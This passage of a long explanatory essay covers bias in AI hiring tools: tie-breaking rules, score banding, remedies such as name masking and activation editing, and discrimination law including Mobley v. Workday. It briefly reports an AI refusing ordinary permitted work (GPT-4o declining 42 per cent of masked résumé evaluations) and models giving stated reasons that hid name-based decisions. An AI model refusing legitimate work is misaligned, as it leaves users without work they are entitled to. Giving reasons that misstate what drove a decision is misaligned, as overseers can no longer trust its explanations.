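Unlike most people, most models treated that case as a tie. The disagreement is about whether past drinking is relevant, which a tie-breaking rule can't settle. The hospital has to decide that before it chooses a rule, and it should do so openly instead of adopting its model's answer by default.

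### Drawing lots

Suppose the hospital has settled which attributes are relevant and two patients are tied. The philosopher John Broome made the classic case for a lottery in "Fairness" (1990). He distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving someone a good, and argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the hospital can't divide it, but it can give them equal chances of getting it, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the kidney.

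Peter Stone adds that a lottery keeps all reasons out of the decision, including bad ones. Anna's first name and her place on the list can't influence a fair draw, even if nobody has measured how much they influence the model.

Critics reply that a chance is worth nothing once it has failed, because the patient who loses the draw is just as badly off as one whom the hospital passed over without a draw. This is a serious objection to Broome's idea that a chance partly satisfies a claim. But it gives little reason to prefer any other rule, because every rule leaves one patient without a kidney, and a lottery at least doesn't favour either patient in advance.

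In a 2024 paper, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that organisations which use machine learning to allocate scarce goods should often randomize even when the scores differ, because people with weaker claims still have claims and because the scores are uncertain. One method is a weighted lottery. If Anna's claim is twice as strong as Mark's, she gets a two-thirds chance of winning. The drawback is that Mark wins a third of the time despite his weaker claim, which may be acceptable for a training course but is much harder to defend for a kidney. An exact tie avoids this drawback because neither person has a stronger claim.

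### First come, first served

Queues are familiar and easy to check, and they don't require anyone to record sex or race. Some sorting routines break ties this way by default. Sometimes waiting time is itself a relevant attribute. A patient who has spent four years on dialysis has suffered longer than one who started last month, so the two aren't tied.

The order in which job applications arrive mostly reflects who heard about the vacancy first and had time to apply. Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, in a 2009 article on scarce medical treatments, objected that queues favour people who are well off and well informed. Choosing the earliest applicant can also pass on an earlier bias. If an advertising auction shows an engineering job to more men than women, as in Lambrecht and Tucker's study, men will tend to apply sooner and win more of the ties. An employer can avoid most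 of this by treating all applications that arrive before a deadline as simultaneous, but it then needs another rule for ties.

### Passing the case to a person

The software could also decline to choose and send both applications to a manager. Some models can decline reliably. TypeSafe's Jev, for example, never named a person in response to Havinga's unanswerable questions. Involving a manager makes someone answerable for the result, and the manager can phone a referee or set a short work test, which may show that the applicants weren't tied after all.

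But handing a tie to a manager may only replace the model's bias with the manager's. A manager who learns nothing new has no better basis than the software for choosing between Anna and Mark. The employers in Boston and Chicago preferred Emily to Lakisha without a computer's recommendation, and the doctors in the hospital study corrected little of the bias in the scores they received.

Review is therefore worth doing when the manager can find out something relevant. Before the review, the software should remove the names and shuffle the two files. The manager should be free to report that the applicants are still tied.

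A person may also see a way out that the software doesn't offer, such as hiring both applicants part-time. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time. Models did so 41 per cent of the time when people had written the additions and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, people's answers suggest many choices between two options seem forced only because nobody has listed a third.

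### Favouring an underrepresented group

An employer might instead break ties in favor of the applicant from the group with fewer people in that job. One argument for this is that applicants who look equal on paper may not be, as with the women whose former employers wrote unfairly harsh references. Another is that a lottery corrects an old imbalance very slowly.

Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, 30 of them women. Each year ten engineers leave, in proportion to the mix of the staff, and every vacancy ends in a tie between a woman and a man. If a lottery decides the ties, the firm can expect to have about 37 women after four years. If women win every tie, it will have about 54. Men can expect to get 20 of the 40 posts filled in that time under the lottery, and none if women win every tie. Real vacancies rarely all end in ties, so the gain for women and the loss for men would usually be much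 smaller.

The individual fairness objection is strongest against an unconditional tie-break like this one, which reduces a man's chance of being chosen in each tie from one half to zero.

European courts and lawmakers have tried to limit this drawback. In 1995, in *Kalanke*, the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen law that gave women automatic priority in ties. Two years later it ruled on the case of Hellmut Marschall, a German teacher who sued after the authorities preferred an equally qualified woman for a higher post. The law of North Rhine-Westphalia gave women priority in ties where they held fewer posts at that level, unless reasons specific to the man tilted the balance in his favour. The court accepted the law because of that exception. It reasoned that equally qualified women may still have worse chances, since employers assume, for example, that they will interrupt their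 careers.

Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 has similar limits. It lets an employer favour a candidate from a group that it reasonably thinks is disadvantaged or underrepresented, provided that she is "as qualified as" her rival, the step is proportionate, and the employer has no policy of favouring that group. A manager may therefore be able to settle one tie in Anna's favour because she is a woman, but a line of code that gives every tie to a woman looks very much like such a policy. To use this tie-break lawfully, an employer would probably need a person to consider each case, and would lose much of the convenience of automation.

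### The same rule at every employer

Each of these rules has different effects when thousands of employers buy the same software. Creel and Hellman worry about lenders all using the same arbitrary tool. Their concern also applies to these employers, and the arithmetic supports it.

Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants each take part in ten ties, one at each of ten employers. Half have an irrelevant cue that adds 0.10 to their log-odds of being chosen, and every tie pairs someone who has the cue with someone who doesn't.

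| How the ten employers settle ties | Total offers | Applicants with no offer |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own coin | 5,000 | About 1 |
| Each samples from the same model at temperature 1 | 5,000 | About 1 |
| Each takes the same model's top answer | 5,000 | 500 |

The number of offers is the same in every row, but under the top-answer rule half of the applicants get ten offers each, nine of which they can't use, and the other half get none. The employers would have to make many more offers to fill their posts, which in practice would let in some of the rejected applicants, but every employer would still consider them last.

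Having many separate decision-makers is better than having one only if their biases differ. A hundred managers who share a prejudice against women will exclude the same people as a single biased model, and their bias will be harder to find. The maker of a shared model can measure a bias once and correct it for every customer. When candidates are exactly tied, employers can avoid the problem by each running a separate lottery, because losing one doesn't affect a candidate's chances in the next.

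### When scores are almost equal

Exact ties are rare among scores with several decimal places, so an employer who wants to use any of these rules has to decide how close is close enough. Suppose Anna scores 84 and Mark 79, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. This means that repeated assessments of the same person would typically differ from that person's average by about 3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

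√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24.

At the usual 95 per cent level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 × 4.24, or about 8.3 points, before we can rule out chance. Anna's 5-point lead is smaller than that. The threshold would be lower if the two scores shared some of their error, for instance because the same strict interviewer assessed both applicants. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be 5.9 points.

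One applicant may still be better than the other even when we can't rule out chance as the explanation for the gap in their scores. If the scores are all we know, the probability that Anna is better is about 88 per cent. Tossing a coin between them would lose the employer an average of 2.5 points per hire compared with always taking the higher scorer. The 95 per cent level is a convention from research, where a scientist can withhold judgement until more data arrive. Employers may use it too, but they have to hire somebody, so a narrower band may suit them better.

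Personnel psychologists call this method banding, and they have argued about it since the early 1990s. Frank Schmidt objected that its logic contradicts itself. If a third applicant, Priya, scores 90, she is within 8 points of Anna, and Anna is within 8 points of Mark, but Priya is 11 points ahead of Mark. If "too close to distinguish" meant "tied", Priya would be tied with Anna, and Anna with Mark, but Priya would not be tied with Mark. An employer who draws lots among everyone within 8 points of the top score includes Anna and excludes Mark, although it can't reliably tell those two apart.

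A weighted lottery avoids a band's sharp cutoff. If Anna's chance against Mark equals the probability that she is better, she wins 88 per cent of the time, and the average loss falls from 2.5 points to about 0.6. Mark still has a chance, which shrinks gradually as the gap between their scores grows. However, a weighted lottery is harder to explain to applicants than a band, and both depend on an accurate estimate of the error. A standard error covers only random error, so it can't reveal a consistent bias in the scoring. If the scoring puts every woman 5 points too low, a woman with 79 is really tied with a man who has 84.

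Treating a wide band of candidates as equal is risky if one group then gets preference. Cheshire Police treated 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to some of them based on protected attributes. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, because the 127 were not equally qualified.

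### Making the draw random

An employer who decides to use a lottery shouldn't ask a language model to run it. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which models failed to randomize their moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors. A model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" may be far from even, and software that always takes the most likely answer would get the same side every time. A preference for Anna could then reappear as a preference for the side assigned to her.

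Ordinary software can choose at random properly, using the random number generator that operating systems provide for cryptography. The program first records who is tied, then gives each person a random number and selects the person with the lowest. It should save the result at once so that a manager can't repeat the draw until the preferred applicant wins. Physical draws can also go wrong. In the American military draft lottery of December 1969, officials mixed the capsules containing birth dates poorly, and men born late in the year tended to get the low numbers that meant an early call-up.

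The draws also need to be independent. Suppose a vendor calculated each applicant's "random" number from their email address to make the results easy to reproduce. The numbers would look random in any single competition, but Mark would have the same number at every employer that used the product. If the lowest number won and his was high, he would lose nearly every tie at those employers.

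## Which remedies reduce the bias

A lottery is a fair way to choose between equally qualified candidates, but employers will still use models to decide which candidates get that far, and many will let a model make the final choice too. A model's makers can try to reduce its bias by changing the training data or the network. Any employer can also try to reduce it by editing the candidate files the model sees, changing the question it is asked, or changing how its answer is used.

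### Better data and a better target

Good evidence supports the remedies that act earliest. In Cowgill's study, engineers given representative data wrote less biased programs, while a reminder had no such effect. Changing what the hospital system was trained to predict removed 84 per cent of its measured bias. But only the people who train a model can use these remedies. An employer that rents a chatbot can't, though it can buy a model trained specifically for hiring.

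Eightfold sells a model for assessing job candidates. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the company's employees Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared it with nine general language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. All the models worked from résumés without names or other personal details. Eightfold's model selected its least favoured racial group at 96 per cent of the rate of its most favoured one, compared with 64 to 81 per cent for the general models. It also ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best general model.

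These are a vendor's figures for its own product. "Successful" meant that the candidate had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so the target was recruiters' decisions, including any prejudiced ones. Like the Texas ratios, the figures don't show whether any of the models treated equal candidates equally. GPT-4o also selected men and women more evenly than Eightfold's model did.

### Masking names

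Removing names can reduce bias that the names cause. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve women's and twelve men's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gap almost disappeared when a filter replaced every name with a placeholder. This was expected, because the women's and men's versions of each résumé were identical without the names.

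GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 per cent of the masked applications, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. The other four models gave identical masked texts different scores in 17 per cent of pairs, even at a temperature of zero. An applicant can lose a close contest because of this instability, and masking won't prevent it. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* similarly reports that models that retrieve résumés can react as much to changes with no demographic meaning as to changes of race or gender.

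Real applications also contain proxies other than names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recounts how Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés it had received. The tool learned to penalize résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to mark down graduates of two women's colleges, and Amazon eventually abandoned it.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details reveal. They took 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. Languages revealed nothing about gender, but the other details raised the model's score for guessing it from 0.47 to 0.98 out of 1. Human volunteers did about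 as well, so removing names may not hide these traits from a manager either. Across 18 models, résumés that suggested a Chinese man did best overall, and those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman tended to do worst.

The researchers chose stereotyped details on purpose, and most real CVs would reveal less. Some details may also be relevant to the job, such as a robotics club for an engineer. But when the only difference was the language listed, the CV that listed Chinese won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

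An employer could also delete languages and hobbies, but might lose something relevant, such as Tamil for a job with Tamil-speaking clients. Summarising the application first may preserve more of what matters. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o requests for things like loans and visas, in English and Dutch. When the models decided directly, they favoured women, younger people and African Americans. When they decided from summaries with the demographic words removed, nearly all the significant differences disappeared. However, the requests averaged only 120 words, which leaves less room for proxies than a CV does.

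### Both orders, or one applicant at a time

Masking does not reduce position bias. The usual remedy is to show the model each pair twice, in opposite orders, and accept its answer only if it picks the same person both times. If the two answers differ, the employer treats the pair as tied and chooses at random.

Scoring applicants separately avoids the problem of order, and in Rozado's hiring experiment it also nearly removed the preference for women. The results were less encouraging in Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, where the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was about 6 percentage points with either method, though the two figures measure different things. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups under separate scoring, but in only two under head-to-head comparison.

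Separate scoring also often gave equally qualified candidates different scores. The 41 versions of each résumé had the same qualifications, so all of them should have tied for the top score. On average, a group reached the top score for only about 30 per cent of the jobs. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) notes that a growing number of researchers recommend comparisons over separate scores because they consider relative judgements more consistent and more like human ones. Employers would benefit from testing both methods on their own files.

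### Anna and Mark, masked and swapped

Suppose Anna and Mark are tied and four irrelevant things affect a model's log-odds of choosing Anna. Her first name adds 0.28. Being listed first adds 0.55, and being listed second subtracts 0.55. Her membership of a women's running club adds 0.10. Mark polished his CV with the same chatbot the employer uses, which subtracts 0.40. The name and position figures match Rozado's hiring experiment. The other two are invented, and the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the effect of a chatbot's writing can be much larger. The table also shows a model with a position effect of only 0.20.

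| What the employer does | Position effect of 0.55 | Position effect of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the names and lists Anna first | +0.53, Anna wins | +0.18, Anna wins |
| Masks the names and lists Anna first | +0.25, Anna wins | −0.10, Mark wins |
| Masks the names and runs both orders | +0.25 and −0.85, lottery | −0.10 and −0.50, Mark wins |
| Also removes the club and the difference in style | +0.55 and −0.55, lottery | +0.20 and −0.20, lottery |

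Masking the candidates' names removes the 0.28 effect of the name. The second model then chooses Mark, because the advantage Anna got from her name had been offsetting the advantage he got from his polished CV. Removing one bias can therefore expose another, in this case a preference for polished CVs.

Running both orders detects the first model's position bias, and the employer correctly draws lots. The second model names Mark both times, so the employer accepts the answer, although nothing relevant supports it. Together, the club and the polished text still favour Mark by 0.30, and any model with a position effect smaller than that will give the same answer in both orders. The check has the same weakness as the confidence thresholds Havinga tested, because an irrelevant cue can make a model's preference strong enough to pass.

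The check can also miss a real difference. If Mark really were better by 0.30 and no other cue remained, the first model would still give contradictory answers, and the lottery would give Anna a 50% chance.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add one sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* by giving seven models the role of hiring manager. The models, from 2023 and early 2024, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. The researchers took 120 real résumés from 24 fields and gave each a typical man's name, a typical woman's name, or a neutral name followed by pronouns. In separate requests, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and what to pay.

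The models were 14.46 per cent more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The figure is relative, so a model that hired 40 of 100 men would hire about 46 of 100 women. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar across all fields and 11 cents at its widest, for Mistral in consulting. An employer who corrected only the hiring bias would leave the pay gap in place.

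The researchers then tried adding two things to the prompt, separately and together: a request for reasons, and an instruction to "uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reliably reduced the bias. With one of these additions, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by pronoun under the plain prompt (*p* = 0.26), but they did under the values statement (*p* < 10⁻⁸⁶). Perhaps the models associate the words "diversity, equity, and inclusion" with hiring more women, even when the instruction is to evaluate everyone fairly. Asking for reasons also had the large side effect of cutting the hiring rate by 15 to 40 per cent.

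Gerszberg and colleagues scored bias as one minus a *p*-value. This score depends on both the size of a gap and the amount of data, so their comparison of prompts shows whether a gap became more or less detectable but not how much it shrank.

Huijzer and Chen had more success. Their best instruction stated rules of equality, told the model to act as an unbiased expert and set out the steps to follow. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 per cent on average, so a gap of 10 points would become about 7.3. Across all their instructions, the gap shrank by an average of 15 per cent when the text stated the person's background and gender, but only 9 per cent when a name implied them, as it usually does in hiring. The instructions worked better on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5.

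The Japanese study doesn't support inferring from this that instructions will work better as models improve. Its models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, were told to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The overall gap went from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be chance. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that the name was still in the text.

### A real company in the prompt

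Earlier researchers, including Tamkin's team, had found that simple instructions could almost eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that this result depended on the tests being simple. They took more than 100 real résumés from information technology, made versions of each with names typical of Black and white men and women, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement warning against favouring any race.

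The instructions seemed to work with a bare job description. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often each open model chose to interview Black applicants than white ones, averaged over the four instructions. A minus sign means white applicants were chosen more often. The last column shows the results after also making a change inside the network, explained below.

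| Model | Bare job | Meta's details | Meta's details and internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details. Asking for brief reasons before the answer removed most of the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. Gender gaps, which favoured women, followed the same pattern but were usually smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity taken from Meta's careers page made little difference.

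The stated reasons did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing the name changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" partly on the grounds that her skills from government work would transfer to a private company, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that he had worked mainly in government. Tan and colleagues also tested asking models for reasons, which slightly increased the average disparity, with large differences between models.

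### Changing the network itself

A maker can train a model further on balanced examples, as Liu and colleagues did, at the risk of overcorrecting.

Karvonen and Marks changed the calculation without any more training. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers ran a model on texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that tracks race or gender. They then found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation *v* with

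*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

Suppose an activation measures 3 along the gender direction *u* when the model reads Anna's CV and −1 when it reads Mark's, and the midpoint is 1. The edit sets both values to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged, so in principle it preserves the information about the candidates' skills.

The edit worked on real résumés even though the directions came from artificial scenarios. It also reduced the effect of a proxy for race. The researchers removed the names and added one line about membership of a college alumni group. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured people from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over people from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After the edit, both models favoured people from Georgetown and Emory, Gemma-3 12B by 2.1 points and Mistral by 1.0.

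On average over the four instructions, the edit kept every gap below 2.5 points. These averages slightly understate the remaining bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. The edit also raised that model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Before the edit, even Black applicants got interviews only 58.6 per cent of the time, so the edit made the model more lenient in general as well as bringing the groups closer together. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points. The other three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

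*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) gives further evidence that such directions affect decisions. Pushing activations along a direction for expertise noticeably changed hiring rates in every model tested. But this kind of editing requires access to the network, which an employer who rents GPT or Claude doesn't have, so the models' makers would have to do it.

### Review by people

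A recruiter can correct a model's list or follow it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how evenly men and women appeared at different stages of recruiting, using a score on which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they found through their own searches scored 0.813. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching did better than those who skipped them, perhaps because the list gave them ideas. But if recruiters chose when to skip the list, the two kinds of search may have differed in other ways.

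There is also evidence that people absorb a model's bias. According to *No Thoughts Just AI*, a paper co-written by Aylin Caliskan and cited in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), biased recommendations alter people's hiring decisions and limit their autonomy. The recruiters who improved on the AI's recommendations also ran their own searches, which gave them candidates the model hadn't shown them. A manager who only approves or rejects a ranked list can't do this. Having the manager read the files before seeing the ranking would probably help.

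### Are programs easier to fix than people?

Sendhil Mullainathan helped run both the résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago and the hospital study. His newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares the two. The résumé experiment took months of faxing applications and waiting for employers to leave voicemail, while the hospital study only required a statistical analysis of patients' records. The software's manufacturer and the researchers each built a prototype that would fix the software, but training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best.

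Mullainathan compares the software to a camera calibrated for white skin, which failed to show his family's faces in a studio portrait. He writes that such a camera is easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The comparison suits cases where the makers overlooked something and nobody meant to harm the customers.

The argument depends on companies storing the data they used to build and test a system, and on a well-funded regulator employing trained auditors to examine them. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States had no such regulation. The hospital study also depended on unusual access to the software's inputs and target. Someone must also want to look for bias, but Webster cites a survey of more than 100 industry professionals which found that companies often treat fairness as less important than accuracy or security.

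Language models strengthen the first half of the argument. Anyone can run a swap test through a public interface, and Hoffstedde and colleagues sent 43,200 requests, far more than anyone could fax to employers. The second half is harder to defend, because the hospital's software had one target to replace and a chatbot has no equivalent. An instruction that worked with a bare job description also failed when the prompt named a real company. An auditor therefore has to test a fix with the prompts and files that an employer actually uses, and repeat the test whenever the maker updates the model.

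### Unbiased because it can't tell

A model can also pass a bias test because it is bad at judging candidates. Webster's 2025 audit covered 13 models from eight public AI services. Grok's fast model was among those that seemed unbiased when names changed. Webster then submitted three nameless résumés for jobs, including ones they didn't match. For a post as a human resources manager, Grok gave 92 out of 100 to the résumé from human resources, 92 to one from a call-centre manager and 89 to one from finance. ChatGPT's fast model gave them 83, 61 and 24.

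In another test, Webster submitted two résumés from waiters and baristas for a finance director post. One was stuffed with financial jargon used nonsensically. Grok's ratings depended almost entirely on the jargon, while ChatGPT rated both résumés very low and called the stuffed one a humorous attempt. Webster calls this problem the "illusion of neutrality". Grok's even treatment of names is therefore poor evidence of fairness, though the audit used few résumés and Grok did rate the original three differently when each was submitted for its own job.

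An auditor can guard against this by adding pairs in which one applicant is clearly better and checking that the model picks the better one. Reporting how many applicants the model accepts also helps, because a model that rejects every applicant treats all groups the same. Under the strictest hiring instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, and Karvonen and Marks had to relax the instruction before they could measure any bias.

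## Who answers for inherited bias in law

Suppose an employer's software breaks a tie between Mark and Anna in Anna's favor because of her first name. Mark might blame the employer, the company that sold the software or the laboratory that trained its model. Each could reply that nobody who works there is prejudiced against men.

### Reasons and effects

How much that reply helps depends on what Mark claims. Usually, a disparate treatment claim depends on the reason for a decision, and a disparate impact claim depends on the decision's effects. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from a lawsuit against the software company Workday, sets out what each claim requires under federal law.

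For disparate treatment, Mark would have to show that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified but lost out, and that the employer treated similar people outside the group better (or that something else about the case suggests discrimination). He would also need facts that point to intent. For disparate impact, he would have to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity between groups. He wouldn't have to show intent, but the employer could defend a practice that the job requires.

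An inherited bias fits neither claim well. People who tie are very clearly similar, but a bias that came from web captions or a base model may have no prejudiced author whose intent Mark could prove. A disparate impact claim doesn't require such an author, but it does require a significant disparity, and a model that uses names only to settle close calls may not produce one.

### A model that reacts to a name

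Suppose a swap test shows that the model picks Anna, and picks Mark once the two names are exchanged. There is a good case for calling this disparate treatment. Federal law forbids employment decisions made "because of" sex, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court explained that test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, as a swap test does. The law does not require hostility. In 1978 the court ruled that Los Angeles's water department could not make women pay more into its pension fund on the grounds that women live longer on average, even though the average was accurate.

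If this reading is right, the size of the bias doesn't matter, because even one man rejected for his sex has a claim. Software also makes the claim easier to prove. A manager can't judge the same file afresh, but an expert could rerun Mark's application under a woman's name, provided the employer kept the prompt and the model version.

On the other reading, software that applies the same weights to everyone is a neutral practice, and its leaning is an effect of that practice. Whoever wrote the Los Angeles pension rule knew that it mentioned women, but nobody wrote a rule about Anna's name. In the Workday case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint contained no facts suggesting that the company wanted its tools to discriminate. The plaintiff argued that Workday knew about the effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about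 a policy's adverse consequences is not enough to show intent.

Much may depend on what the model responds to. If it responds to the sex that a name implies, the first reading seems stronger, because the model is then effectively basing its choice on sex.

Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models seemed to favor common names. Because that preference doesn't depend on race itself, it is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

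Intent matters less in British law. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a 61-year-old man had to pay to use a swimming pool while his wife, also 61, got in free, because the council gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct discrimination, although the council had only meant to help pensioners. A British court might therefore hold an employer liable for using a model whose choices depend on people's names, without proof that a programmer was prejudiced.

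### A software vendor as the employer's agent

The Workday case is the main American test of who answers for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday on February 21, 2023. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, he said he had applied for at least 80 to 100 jobs with employers he believed used Workday for screening, and was rejected each time. He alleged disparate impact and intentional discrimination, and argued that Workday was an "employment agency".

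The court dismissed this complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was such an agency, but it let him amend the complaint. According to the law firm Proskauer, he then added the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024. She ruled that a vendor can be liable if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in that decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, and cited an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

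At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. So nobody would answer for the vendor's intent unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. If the vendor doesn't know about the bias either, as may happen when a tool inherits it from a base model, a claim based on intent has no obvious defendant, leaving a disparate impact claim.

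Lin let the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability go ahead. She also found it plausible that the software could infer Mobley's race from his degree from Morehouse College and his age from his graduation in 1995. Such a proxy can help applicants as well as hurt them, and two of the open models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Morehouse alumni.

### Fifteen thousand applicants over forty

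On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covers applicants since September 24, 2020 who were aged 40 or over and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting, could count as not being recommended.

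Members don't have to show that they would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. In a tie, an applicant who might have lost a fair coin toss could therefore still ask the court to stop a biased one, though a claim for money would need more proof.

Mobley's side later added plaintiffs and claims. On March 6, 2026, the court issued a mixed ruling on the expanded complaint. The lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the ruling as "not much, carry on". On June 22, Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California law. Workday had objected that many of the applicants and jobs were outside California, but it allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, point out that under this law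 a vendor is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

Lin also declined to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

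The age claim has a legal weakness because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that only employees, not applicants, can sue for disparate impact under the age discrimination law. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action as well. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, quotes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10. One opposes the class action. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, arguing that for most of them "there is no evidence" that Workday's AI scored them. The hearing on both is due on March 9, 2027. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's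 BIN 1340, draws on Reuters and gives the same date for the class action hearing.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone. Lin's rulings concern whether the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law, and who may sue together. Workday calls the claims false. It told the trade publication HR Dive that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

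The evidence made public so far would be unlikely to reveal a small bias. Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail. The plaintiffs' own figures for 2024 are more than 356 million applications through Workday and 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. A feature could noticeably reduce an older applicant's chances even if both groups of employers mostly sent rejections.

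Mobley's hundred rejections are weak statistical evidence for the same reason. If every application had that average chance, about one person in 2,700 would fail a hundred times in a row by luck alone, and a great many people apply to Workday's customers. A convincing answer would require the scores and the applicants' ages. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert did not analyse age.

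### The federal retreat

The federal EEOC backed Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, and in December 2026 the EEOC decided to rescind its four-fifths guidelines.

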